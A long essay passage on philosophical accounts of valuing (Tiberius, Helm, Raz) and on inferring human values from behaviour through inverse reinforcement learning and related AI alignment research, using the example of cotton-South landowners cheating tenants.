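The philosopher Valerie Tiberius treats valuing as a looser pattern. In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), she describes it as a relatively stable combination of desires, emotions and judgements about the same thing. In the clearest cases, all three fit together. Someone who values music wants to play, enjoys playing, and thinks playing is a good way to spend part of a life. A person can also value something less fully, when one of the three is weaker. The depressed mother still thinks her daughter matters and still wants her to be happy, so Tiberius can say she values her daughter, even though her emotions support that value much less for now.

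Tiberius needs an account of valuing because she thinks a person's life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils appropriate values over time. Roughly, values are appropriate if they suit the person's emotions and desires, hold up when the person reflects on them, and can be fulfilled together over a lifetime.

A young doctor might think medicine the most worthwhile career, but dread every shift and be happy only outdoors. His desires and emotions give his judgement little support. He could leave medicine, try to change what he feels, or reconsider what practising medicine requires and perhaps find that he enjoys working for a mountain rescue team. Each option would bring his desires, emotions and judgement closer together, and he can compare them without first deciding whether medicine is valuable in itself. If he also wants to be home with his three small children every evening,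 he has to ask whether any version of the career would allow that.

Helm and Tiberius would describe much of this doctor's trouble in the same way, but they differ about why it is a trouble. For Helm, a man who judges that medicine matters but feels nothing for it is failing to do what his own judgement requires. For Tiberius, the mismatch makes his life go worse. Her reason is easier to explain to the doctor, who can tell that he is miserable, but it is limited because it depends on his own good. A landowner's values could be appropriate in her sense if he enjoys getting rich, has no doubts about his methods and has plenty of time for his family. Her theory is about what is good for the person who has the values, and someone can object to what the landowner does to his tenants without thinking that it is bad for him.

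### Shared resentment, gratitude and guilt

Helm extended his account from individuals to groups in *Communities of Respect* (2017), using what philosophers since P. F. Strawson have called reactive attitudes. These are the emotions with which people hold one another responsible, such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. According to Helm, rational patterns of these emotions across a group constitute its shared norms and give members the authority to hold one another to them. A family, a club, a religious group or a political party can be such a community.

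A village choir might expect its singers to come to rehearsals on time. When a tenor arrives late, the singers he kept waiting resent it, others disapprove on their behalf, and he feels guilty. When an alto gives up her evening to teach him the part he missed, he is grateful. Each of these emotions makes the others appropriate, as with the father's fear and relief, but here the emotions belong to different people. If the tenor feels no guilt, his lack of guilt is a mistake by the choir's standard, and the others can tell him so. If nobody minds when anyone is late, the choir has no norm of punctuality, even if its written rules require it.

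This goes further than a group's voting procedure, which can produce a judgement that no member cares about. The singers' resentment and guilt also imply that the tenor owed them an apology, a kind of obligation that Adler's treatment of norms left out.

Responsibility involves a second circle. People are responsible partly because they are fitting targets of resentment and gratitude, and those emotions fit only people who are responsible. Helm treats this circle as he treated the first, by appealing to the whole pattern. He concludes from it that only members of a community of respect can be responsible agents. The choir example does not require so strong a conclusion, since the tenor could have learned to feel guilt elsewhere and still be bound by the choir's norms because he joined it.

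### Opera and the values that practices create

Helm's choir example explains how singers come to have a norm about rehearsals, but not what makes the singing good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) argued in *The Practice of Value* that shared practices play a part in that too. His question was what it takes for a value to exist at all, whereas pattern accounts have mainly been about what it is for people to value something.

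Raz pointed out that opera arose at a particular time, out of earlier forms, and that anyone who understands what an opera is must know something about what makes one good, such as words and music that enrich each other. If the practice of opera created the form, and standards of success are part of the form, then the practice created those standards too. Raz found it odd to suppose that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a kind of excellence that had always been there unnoticed. Nobody could write a good opera before opera existed, just as nobody could make a brilliant queen sacrifice before there was a game with queens in it.

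Raz's special social dependence thesis holds that some values exist only if people have at some time had a practice that sustains them. People sustain a value if they act roughly as they would if they knew of it, and do so because they believe that acting this way is worthwhile. They may understand the value poorly or mistake it for another one. The value can also outlast the practice. We can still appreciate the excellence of Greek tragedy, although the festivals that produced it ended long ago.

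The thesis has important exceptions. The pleasure of a warm bath, the beauty of a sunset, the worth of a person, and at least some forms of freedom and justice do not need a practice to exist. Raz noted that people can be free without anyone realising it. A more general thesis covers some of these values indirectly, because part of their point may depend on practices. Freedom, for example, is good largely because it lets people pursue other things, and many of those things, such as friendship or a profession, depend on practices.

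An opponent could accept the history of opera but argue that its excellence was always possible, and that people needed the practice only to appreciate it, as they need certain concepts to appreciate mountains. Raz considered this objection and replied that it does not fit how people think about art forms, friendships and states. His reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because some people do think of composers as discoverers.

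### Why Raz is not a relativist

Raz held that a practice brings a value into existence, but that the value then applies beyond the people who have the practice. "Once a value comes into being it bears on everything", he said. On his view, a society without opera is missing something good, whether or not its members think so.

He also distinguished the practice a value depends on from the reasons it is a value. Giving someone flowers on their birthday is appropriate partly because other people think so, which makes it a conventional good. But nobody thinks lilies are beautiful because other people say they are. If a critic asks why an opera is good, the answer concerns its music, its words and how they work together, not the fact that people buy tickets.

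Relativism attracts people partly because different societies admire incompatible things, and it seems arrogant to say that all but one are mistaken. Raz thought that judging things by their kind solves most of this problem. A feature that improves a Byzantine church might spoil a Gothic one, but we can call both churches excellent without contradiction because we judge each as the kind of church it is. He applied the same reasoning to criminal trials. A system in which opposing lawyers argue before a neutral judge and one in which officials lead the inquiry can each be good of its kind while lacking what makes the other good.

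But some disagreements are about a single kind. Two critics who know opera well may disagree about how much the words should matter, and the practice may be too vague to settle the question. Raz held that both critics can then be right, just as two pianists can give very different and equally good performances of a Schubert sonata. This resembles Dennett's view of Jones and Brown, except that the critics have to defend their accounts by argument, while Jones and Brown have to defend theirs by winning bets.

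Critics have questioned in print whether the position is stable. Harcourt, reviewing *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, another of Raz's 2001 books, examined its claim that values are universal even when they depend on society. One of Raz's requirements was that a universal value could in principle be found at any place and time. Harcourt objected that some merits of an English-language film in the Bollywood style could not have existed before films did. Raz's answer was that the social conditions for such films could have come about at any time. Harcourt thought this a bad inference, because something that could have become possible earlier was not necessarily possible earlier. He added that Raz does not need the requirement, because a merit can improve everything that has it, wherever it occurs, even if it could occur only after 1930.

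Harcourt was more impressed by what Raz's view implies about knowledge. Sceptics point out that people's beliefs about value follow their society's practices, and infer that these beliefs do not respond to value itself. The inference fails if some values depend on practices, because a belief may then respond to a value by responding to the practice. The reply is ingenious, but it helps only where the practice sustains a real value. A planter's belief that a sharp settlement is a fine achievement also follows his society's practices, but this does not show that it responds to a real value.

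In *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, a commentary on Raz's lectures, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2003) drew on Kant to argue that humanity is the ultimate source of value, because its fundamental characteristic is the power to set ends. Raz had held nearly the opposite view, that people are special as valuers because they can appreciate and engage with values, and that there would be little point in being a valuer if there were nothing of value to engage with. On Korsgaard's view, opera presumably matters because people have made it one of their ends. The difference hardly affects how anyone should judge an opera, but it may affect how someone can defend a person whom a whole community treats as worthless.

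Others have accepted the outline of Raz's position but objected to saying that values come into existence. Domazet (2009), in *On What Value, My Lord?*, proposed a similar view that assumes less about what exists, for judges who have to decide cases among people with conflicting values. Raz admitted that he found it somewhat awkward to think of values as existing at all.

### Authority in an unjust community

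People in the cotton South shared patterns of feeling as well as conduct. White landowners resented a tenant who asked to see the accounts, and their neighbours would have disapproved of him too. Some tenants may have felt guilty for causing trouble. If such patterns give a norm its authority, then the norm "tenants must not question the books" had authority, and a tenant who broke it did something wrong.

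Dennett's test does not raise this problem, because it only determines whether a pattern exists. Helm's 2001 account helps the tenant only as long as the landowner professes honesty toward everyone. Once the landowner says he meant honesty among white people, his judgements and feelings agree.

The account of communities offers more, since members of a community of respect owe one another respect and can each demand it. Helm describes members as having dignity and the authority to hold others to the norms. A tenant whom nobody allows to complain lacks that standing, so one can argue that the landowners never treated him as a member and that their norm does not bind him. But he then seems to lose the protection of the community's other norms, including the landowner's duty of honesty. Membership would extend that duty to him but would also require him to keep quiet about the books.

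Helm can avoid this problem by drawing on his more recent work on social roles. A community that has a role such as "tenant" also has some understanding of the people who occupy it and of why the role makes sense. The experience of those people may contradict that understanding. If landowners justify keeping the books by saying that tenants cannot manage money, a tenant who has kept accurate figures for ten years knows that this is false. He can argue that the role rests on a mistake, as well as that it makes him poor. The landowners Myrdal described did rely on false beliefs about Black Americans, so their tenants would have had ample grounds for this criticism.

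It works less well against a community that makes no excuses. Landowners could concede that tenants are honest and good with figures, and say that the purpose of the role is to make landowners rich. A tenant would find nothing false in that description, so his objection to it would need some support besides the community's misunderstanding of him. Helm ultimately aims to explain moral values as those of a community that includes all persons, and the tenant obviously belongs to it. But if that community consists in resentment, gratitude and guilt that people actually share, it barely existed between landowners and tenants in the 1930s. If it consists in what people ought to feel towards one another, Helm has to explain where that "ought" comes from when existing patterns of emotion conflict with it.

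Raz fares best, because he treats a sustaining practice as necessary for many values but sufficient for none. He observed that the practices that create friendship also create betrayal, and a plantation's yearly settlement could likewise create new ways of cheating people. He said that people must use all the concepts, information and arguments they have, including any that the community in question lacks, to find out whether a practice sustains something good or something evil. He also held that justice, in the sense of not being treated unjustly, does not depend on a practice, so a tenant could suffer an injustice in a county where nobody had ever thought of it as one.

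The landowner may be unmoved by this argument, and his upbringing may have left him unable to follow it. Raz accepted that gaps in people's concepts and reasoning can prevent them from recognising what is good, and thought this true on any theory of value. The tenant can still argue that he grew the cotton and that they agreed on his share, which doesn't depend on how anyone in the county feels.

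## Inferring human values from behaviour by machine, 2000 to 2026

Since 2000, computer scientists have tried to work out what people want by giving a machine a record of what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method, called inverse reinforcement learning, that year. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

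A machine could copy what people do without inferring what they want. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why economists, who independently developed methods very similar to inverse reinforcement learning, often need to know what people want as well. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past sales to show what Danes would do if it fell. By first estimating what Danes wanted from their cars, economists could calculate the effect of a cut. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. Google has applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million journeys to learn how travellers weigh time against things like hills and scenery, and has used the results to recommend better routes.

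Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) review the early methods in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The first ones assumed that people choose well, and looked for the reward under which the observed conduct beat the alternatives by the widest margin. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often. If *Q*(*a*) is the total reward that a person can expect after action *a*, then for any two actions

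P(*a*) / P(*b*) = e^(*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*)).

Suppose a woman walks home by the quiet road nine days out of ten and by the busy road on the tenth. She takes the quiet road nine times as often, so the method assigns it a value to her about 2.2 units higher (ln 9 ≈ 2.2) and treats her choice of the busy road as a slip.

This is reasonable if people make mistakes at random, but many mistakes follow a pattern. A man who wants to give up smoking may light a cigarette every morning for years, and the equation will imply that he is very fond of smoking.

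### Three explanations of the same conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could infer about someone without knowing how rational they are. They explained a person's behaviour with a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into action and includes the person's biases. The person's policy, *π*, is what they do in every situation. A planner and a reward fit the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

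Suppose the landowner's policy is to pay white people what he owes them and to cheat Black tenants. Each row of this table fits that policy.

| What each action is worth to him | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Paying white people and cheating Black tenants are worth 1, and the alternatives 0 | He does what is worth most |
| Paying white people and cheating Black tenants are worth −1, and the alternatives 0 | He does what is worth least |
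| Everything is worth 0 | He follows a fixed rule: pay white people, cheat Black tenants |

A man who gets what he wants, a man who always does what he least wants to do, and a man who wants nothing could all keep identical account books. The same problem arises for any explanation of conduct as a planner *p* applied to a reward *R*. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same conduct as *p* applied to *R*, because the two minus signs cancel.

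Any reward function fits the landowner's behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward altogether. He might want above all for his tenants to prosper, and follow his rule regardless. This would be a serious problem for a machine meant to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the difference between the best total reward available and the total that a policy achieves. Whatever the machine does, he might have a reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

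Watching the landowner for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. The result therefore challenges theories that identify values with outward dispositions, as well as those that rely on a person's record. A pattern theorist could reply that the landowner's values just are these dispositions, and that the table describes them in three ways. But then the theorist cannot say that one of the men succeeds at every settlement and another fails at every one. Pattern theorists usually want to distinguish a lapse from an exception, and they need something besides the acts to do so.

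Feelings are an obvious candidate. A man who always did what he least wanted would presumably be miserable, and a broad dispositional theory includes his misery. But an observer who relies on that misery has to assume that people are miserable when they get what they don't want. The assumption is surely true of most people, but it isn't in the books.

### Why simplicity does not choose between them

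Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They argued that, by this measure, Occam's razor does not rule out the theory that a man always does what he least wants, although most people would call that theory needlessly complicated.

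Any planner and reward that fit the landowner also give his policy, since a programmer only has to apply one to the other. A program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a programmer who has the policy can produce any row of the table with a few more lines. For the man who wants nothing, the extra lines amount to "ignore the reward and do this". If *K* is the length of the shortest program and *c* is a small number, then

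*K*(any row of the table) ≤ *K*(*π*) + *c*, and *K*(*π*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c* for every *p* and *R* that fit.

So no sensible account of the landowner can be much simpler than the three in the table. A sensible account is also hardly simpler than its reversal, which only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that a sensible account would be more complicated, because it would have to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include how much the irrelevant number changed the price they would pay for each good. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on the choice of programming language, but holds in any language that can concisely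 express operations like reversing a sign.

The result limits what Dennett's test can establish. A short description of the landowner's conduct shows that the conduct has a pattern, but it doesn't show which part of the description is about what he wants. In the table, the man who gets what he wants has a value that is just whatever leads him to do what he does, which is the kind of value that Martin and Lembo ridiculed.

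One possible objection is that the shortest program for a person's policy may already contain something like goals. The shortest program that plays chess like a master probably searches for winning moves rather than listing a reply to every position. Adding "ignore the reward" at the top would not remove the search, so an observer could still look for the goal there. This works for chess because we know what winning is. With a person, the observer would still have to decide which parts of the program are goals and which are mistakes.

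### What else an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises "normative assumptions". One might be that people usually do what they want, which excludes the reversed landowner. Another might be that people who regret an act often did not want to do it, which would help with the smoker. People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. But the assumptions are not the same everywhere. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values.

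In the cotton South, a machine's inferences about tenants' values would depend heavily on who supplied its assumptions. If planters supplied them, it might infer that a tenant who stayed after a bad settlement did not much mind being cheated. If it also had information about debt and eviction, it could better explain why he stayed.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used human data to test an assumption about how people plan. In two simulated tasks, 52 people crossed a road through traffic and 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The standard method assumes that people consider all future reward. Kim and colleagues assumed instead that people look a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number varies with the situation. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the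 person's in episodes held out for testing.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Reward with limited, varying foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Copying, with no reward | 69% | 79% |

The more realistic assumption of limited foresight helped, but copying predicted single actions best. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as copying. When each model performed the whole task, the success rate of the model with limited foresight differed from the participants' by about 18 percentage points when crossing and 12 when overtaking, compared with 19 and 14 for copying. The model with unlimited foresight did much worse at crossing, with a difference of 28 points. Copying also matched how often the participants took each action at least as closely as either reward model did.

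The inferred rewards also provide information that a copy of the participants' behaviour does not. In all ten kinds of traffic situation, the reward favoured walking forward over standing still, although in six of them the participants stood still more often. The model therefore describes people who want to get across but wait because of the cars. The rewards inferred with limited and unlimited foresight were similar, with correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, so this description depends little on which is assumed. But both models assume that people seek reward, so the experiment could not have detected someone who avoided it. A harder test would change the task, perhaps by penalising collisions much more heavily, and see whether the rewards then predicted behaviour better than copying did.

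Records can also leave out what the person saw. A doctor may withhold a drug because the patient looks frail. If nobody writes that down, a machine that reads the chart may infer that the doctor cares little about treating the disease. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much might be missing and tests it on simulations and intensive-care records.

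A person may not notice information even when it is available. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention, then looked for the reward that best explained its driving on the false assumption that it noticed everything. The resulting model drove much more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach its destination.

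### What people attend to when they choose

That simulation treats inattention as a limit on how well someone pursues what they want, but people also fail to notice things because they do not care about them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values by what people attend to. It starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper conversation, but only the second criterion shows what she cares about.

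They define a value as a set of such criteria that people often use together in a certain kind of choice. They call the criteria "constitutive" because the person regards attending to them as part of living well. The definition is close to a pattern account based on attention rather than outward conduct, though calling the criteria constitutive does not amount to claiming that a value consists in a pattern. The definition can also distinguish between people who use the same word for what they value. One person who values honesty may look for chances to admit the limits of what she knows, while another notices whether her words feel true as she speaks them. An observer of the landowner could ask whether he checks at settlement that the sums are right, or only whether the tenant looks likely to complain.

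Klingefjord and colleagues tried the idea on 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model then interviewed the participant about what mattered in answering it. If the participant offered a slogan, the model asked about choices from their own life and what they had paid attention to when making them. About 97 per cent ended up with a written description of a value.

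The participants also read short stories by the model in which someone moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The result was a network of 85 values with 100 links from a less wise value to a wiser one. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same proportion thought their own value had been placed fairly. They endorsed values from a different question about as often as values from their own (38.3 per cent of the time compared with 38.2), so the descriptions were not tied to one topic.

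People evidently recognise themselves in these descriptions, but the trial did not check whether they attend to such things when they choose. An interviewer who steers someone away from slogans may help her remember what she noticed, or may supply an attractive phrase for her to accept, as an anthropologist might with a Navajo weaver. The stories raise a similar worry, because the researchers had the model write them to make each change seem a plausible gain in wisdom. Researchers could compare the descriptions with what people do, including where they look and what they ask about, which indicate what they attend to. Without that comparison, the landowner could give a moving account of honesty and researchers would not know whether he acted on it.

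### Doing what a person like me does

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explain human conduct without reference to reward. In their model, people act as if they were working out what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in such a situation. They describe this as pattern completion, like a language model continuing a text with words likely to come next.

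In one example, Alice's memory contains "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and she sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. She will probably also eat the banana if she remembers that apples are forbidden, but that memory will affect what she does with apples in other situations too.

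Alice is like the landowner who wants nothing and follows a rule, but more flexible. But the sentence "Alice likes to eat apples" serves much the same function as a reward, so one could say her preference has only changed form. Leibo and colleagues can answer that the sentence influences her as any other memory does, by making some continuations more likely.

The theory explains the landowner well. He has seen all his life how men like him settle accounts with white people and with Black tenants, so he needs no general principle of honesty that switches on and off. The theory's prediction is less clear for a planter's son who pays his tenants fairly when none of his neighbours do. He may be doing what a good Christian does rather than what a planter does. But unless an observer can tell beforehand which pattern he will complete, the theory fits whatever he does.

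Leibo and colleagues support the theory mainly by reinterpreting earlier findings. In a 1983 study, people rated their lives as less satisfying after writing vivid descriptions of bad memories, as if completing the pattern they had begun. Another finding comes from patients whose surgeons disconnected the two halves of their brain to treat epilepsy. If an experimenter shows each half a different reason for acting and asks the patient to explain the resulting action, the patient confidently gives a reason that fits what the speaking half saw. Both findings are also reasons for caution about interviews like those of Klingefjord and colleagues.

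Leibo and colleagues define norms by widespread conventions of approval and disapproval, and accept that these can sustain bad behaviour, so appropriate conduct need not be good. They present their account as a useful model, not a description of what people are really like, so they do not claim that a person's values consist in completed patterns.

### Looking inside the head

If conduct fits too many explanations, researchers could look for values in the mechanisms that produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want him to enjoy winning.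 Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this only works if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and nothing in a brain has a label. Suppose an experimenter finds brain cells that fire more strongly whenever someone is about to choose an option, and calls their activity a value signal. Because the experimenter identified the signal by its connection with choice, it cannot independently show that the person wanted what they chose. It might equally register habit. A signal can also lose its meaning, as the success signal of the simulated robot that circled lights did when the robot's way of moving changed.

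Brain measurements might be more useful for studying the planner. Kim and colleagues propose testing their estimates of foresight by putting people under time pressure and recording activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. If the recordings showed how far ahead someone was planning, researchers would need one fewer assumption about the reward.

On the model of Leibo and colleagues, some values may be hard to find in any one place. They think a person first stores a rule as separate memories, which depend on the hippocampus. If the person recalls the rule often enough, it becomes part of the network that completes patterns, and then affects conduct without having to be remembered. People with damage to the hippocampus keep old memories but cannot form lasting new ones, so on this theory they should presumably keep their old standards and have trouble acquiring new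 ones. A landowner who had absorbed his community's rules in this way would have no stored sentence about tenants for a scanner to find. His value would still be in his brain, but as a disposition of the whole network, which is close to what a pattern theorist would say.

### What alignment researchers assume about values

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act according to human values, have mostly relied on preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 of the field's papers to find out what researchers assume values are. They began with four very influential papers and collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

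Two readers judged each paper against 13 questions, including whether it defines values, whether it treats them as preferences or principles, and whether they can change. The readers also recorded whether the paper's account of values was "thin" (dealing only with calculation and means to ends) or "thick" (describing values within the life of a society).

Of the papers reviewed, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility. Only 9 per cent based values on principles. About 91 per cent did not say whose values they meant. Two-thirds gave a thin account of values and 3 per cent a thick one.

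Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report that the readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time, but the figures they give for each question average about 70 per cent. Agreement was 86 per cent on preferences or principles and 84 per cent on utility, but only 53 per cent on thin or thick and 51 per cent on whether values change. High agreement can also be partly due to chance. The readers agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, but 90 per cent of the papers did so, and two people who gave that answer at random 90 per cent of the time would agree on more than 80 per cent of papers.

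The selection probably affected the results too, because three of the four starting papers are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The study is good evidence about that influential line of research, but weaker evidence about everyone who has written on AI and human values. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the questions are hard to answer with only two options.

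They would like alignment researchers to learn from anthropology. They object that economic theory treats the habits of market societies as human nature, although people lived without market economies for 99 per cent of their history. They prefer Graeber's account of value as the importance people see in their own actions. They also compare values to emotions, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett understands as a category whose instances vary greatly with the situation. On this view, a machine that had learned what honesty means among planters would still have to learn what it means among the Navajo.

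The best argument for their proposal may be Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If a machine needs assumptions about people before it can interpret their behaviour, an ethnographer is well placed to supply those assumptions. For example, a machine that watched a Gawan islander give away his yams might infer that he had little use for them, whereas someone who knew about the kula exchange would realise that he wanted to become famous.

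Anthropologists face some of the same difficulties, however, since Graeber's measure of value also relies on inference from conduct. Smart and colleagues also dismiss psychology too quickly. They call Schwartz's theory ultimately a theory of a single value, on the grounds that people rank their values, but that ranking still contains ten values that conflict with one another.

A thick description also depends on who gives it. A planter would say that on settlement day he looked after people who could not manage money, while his tenant would say that the planter robbed him. An ethnographer could record both accounts, but a machine that had to infer from the planter's conduct what he wanted would reach different conclusions depending on which account it relied on.
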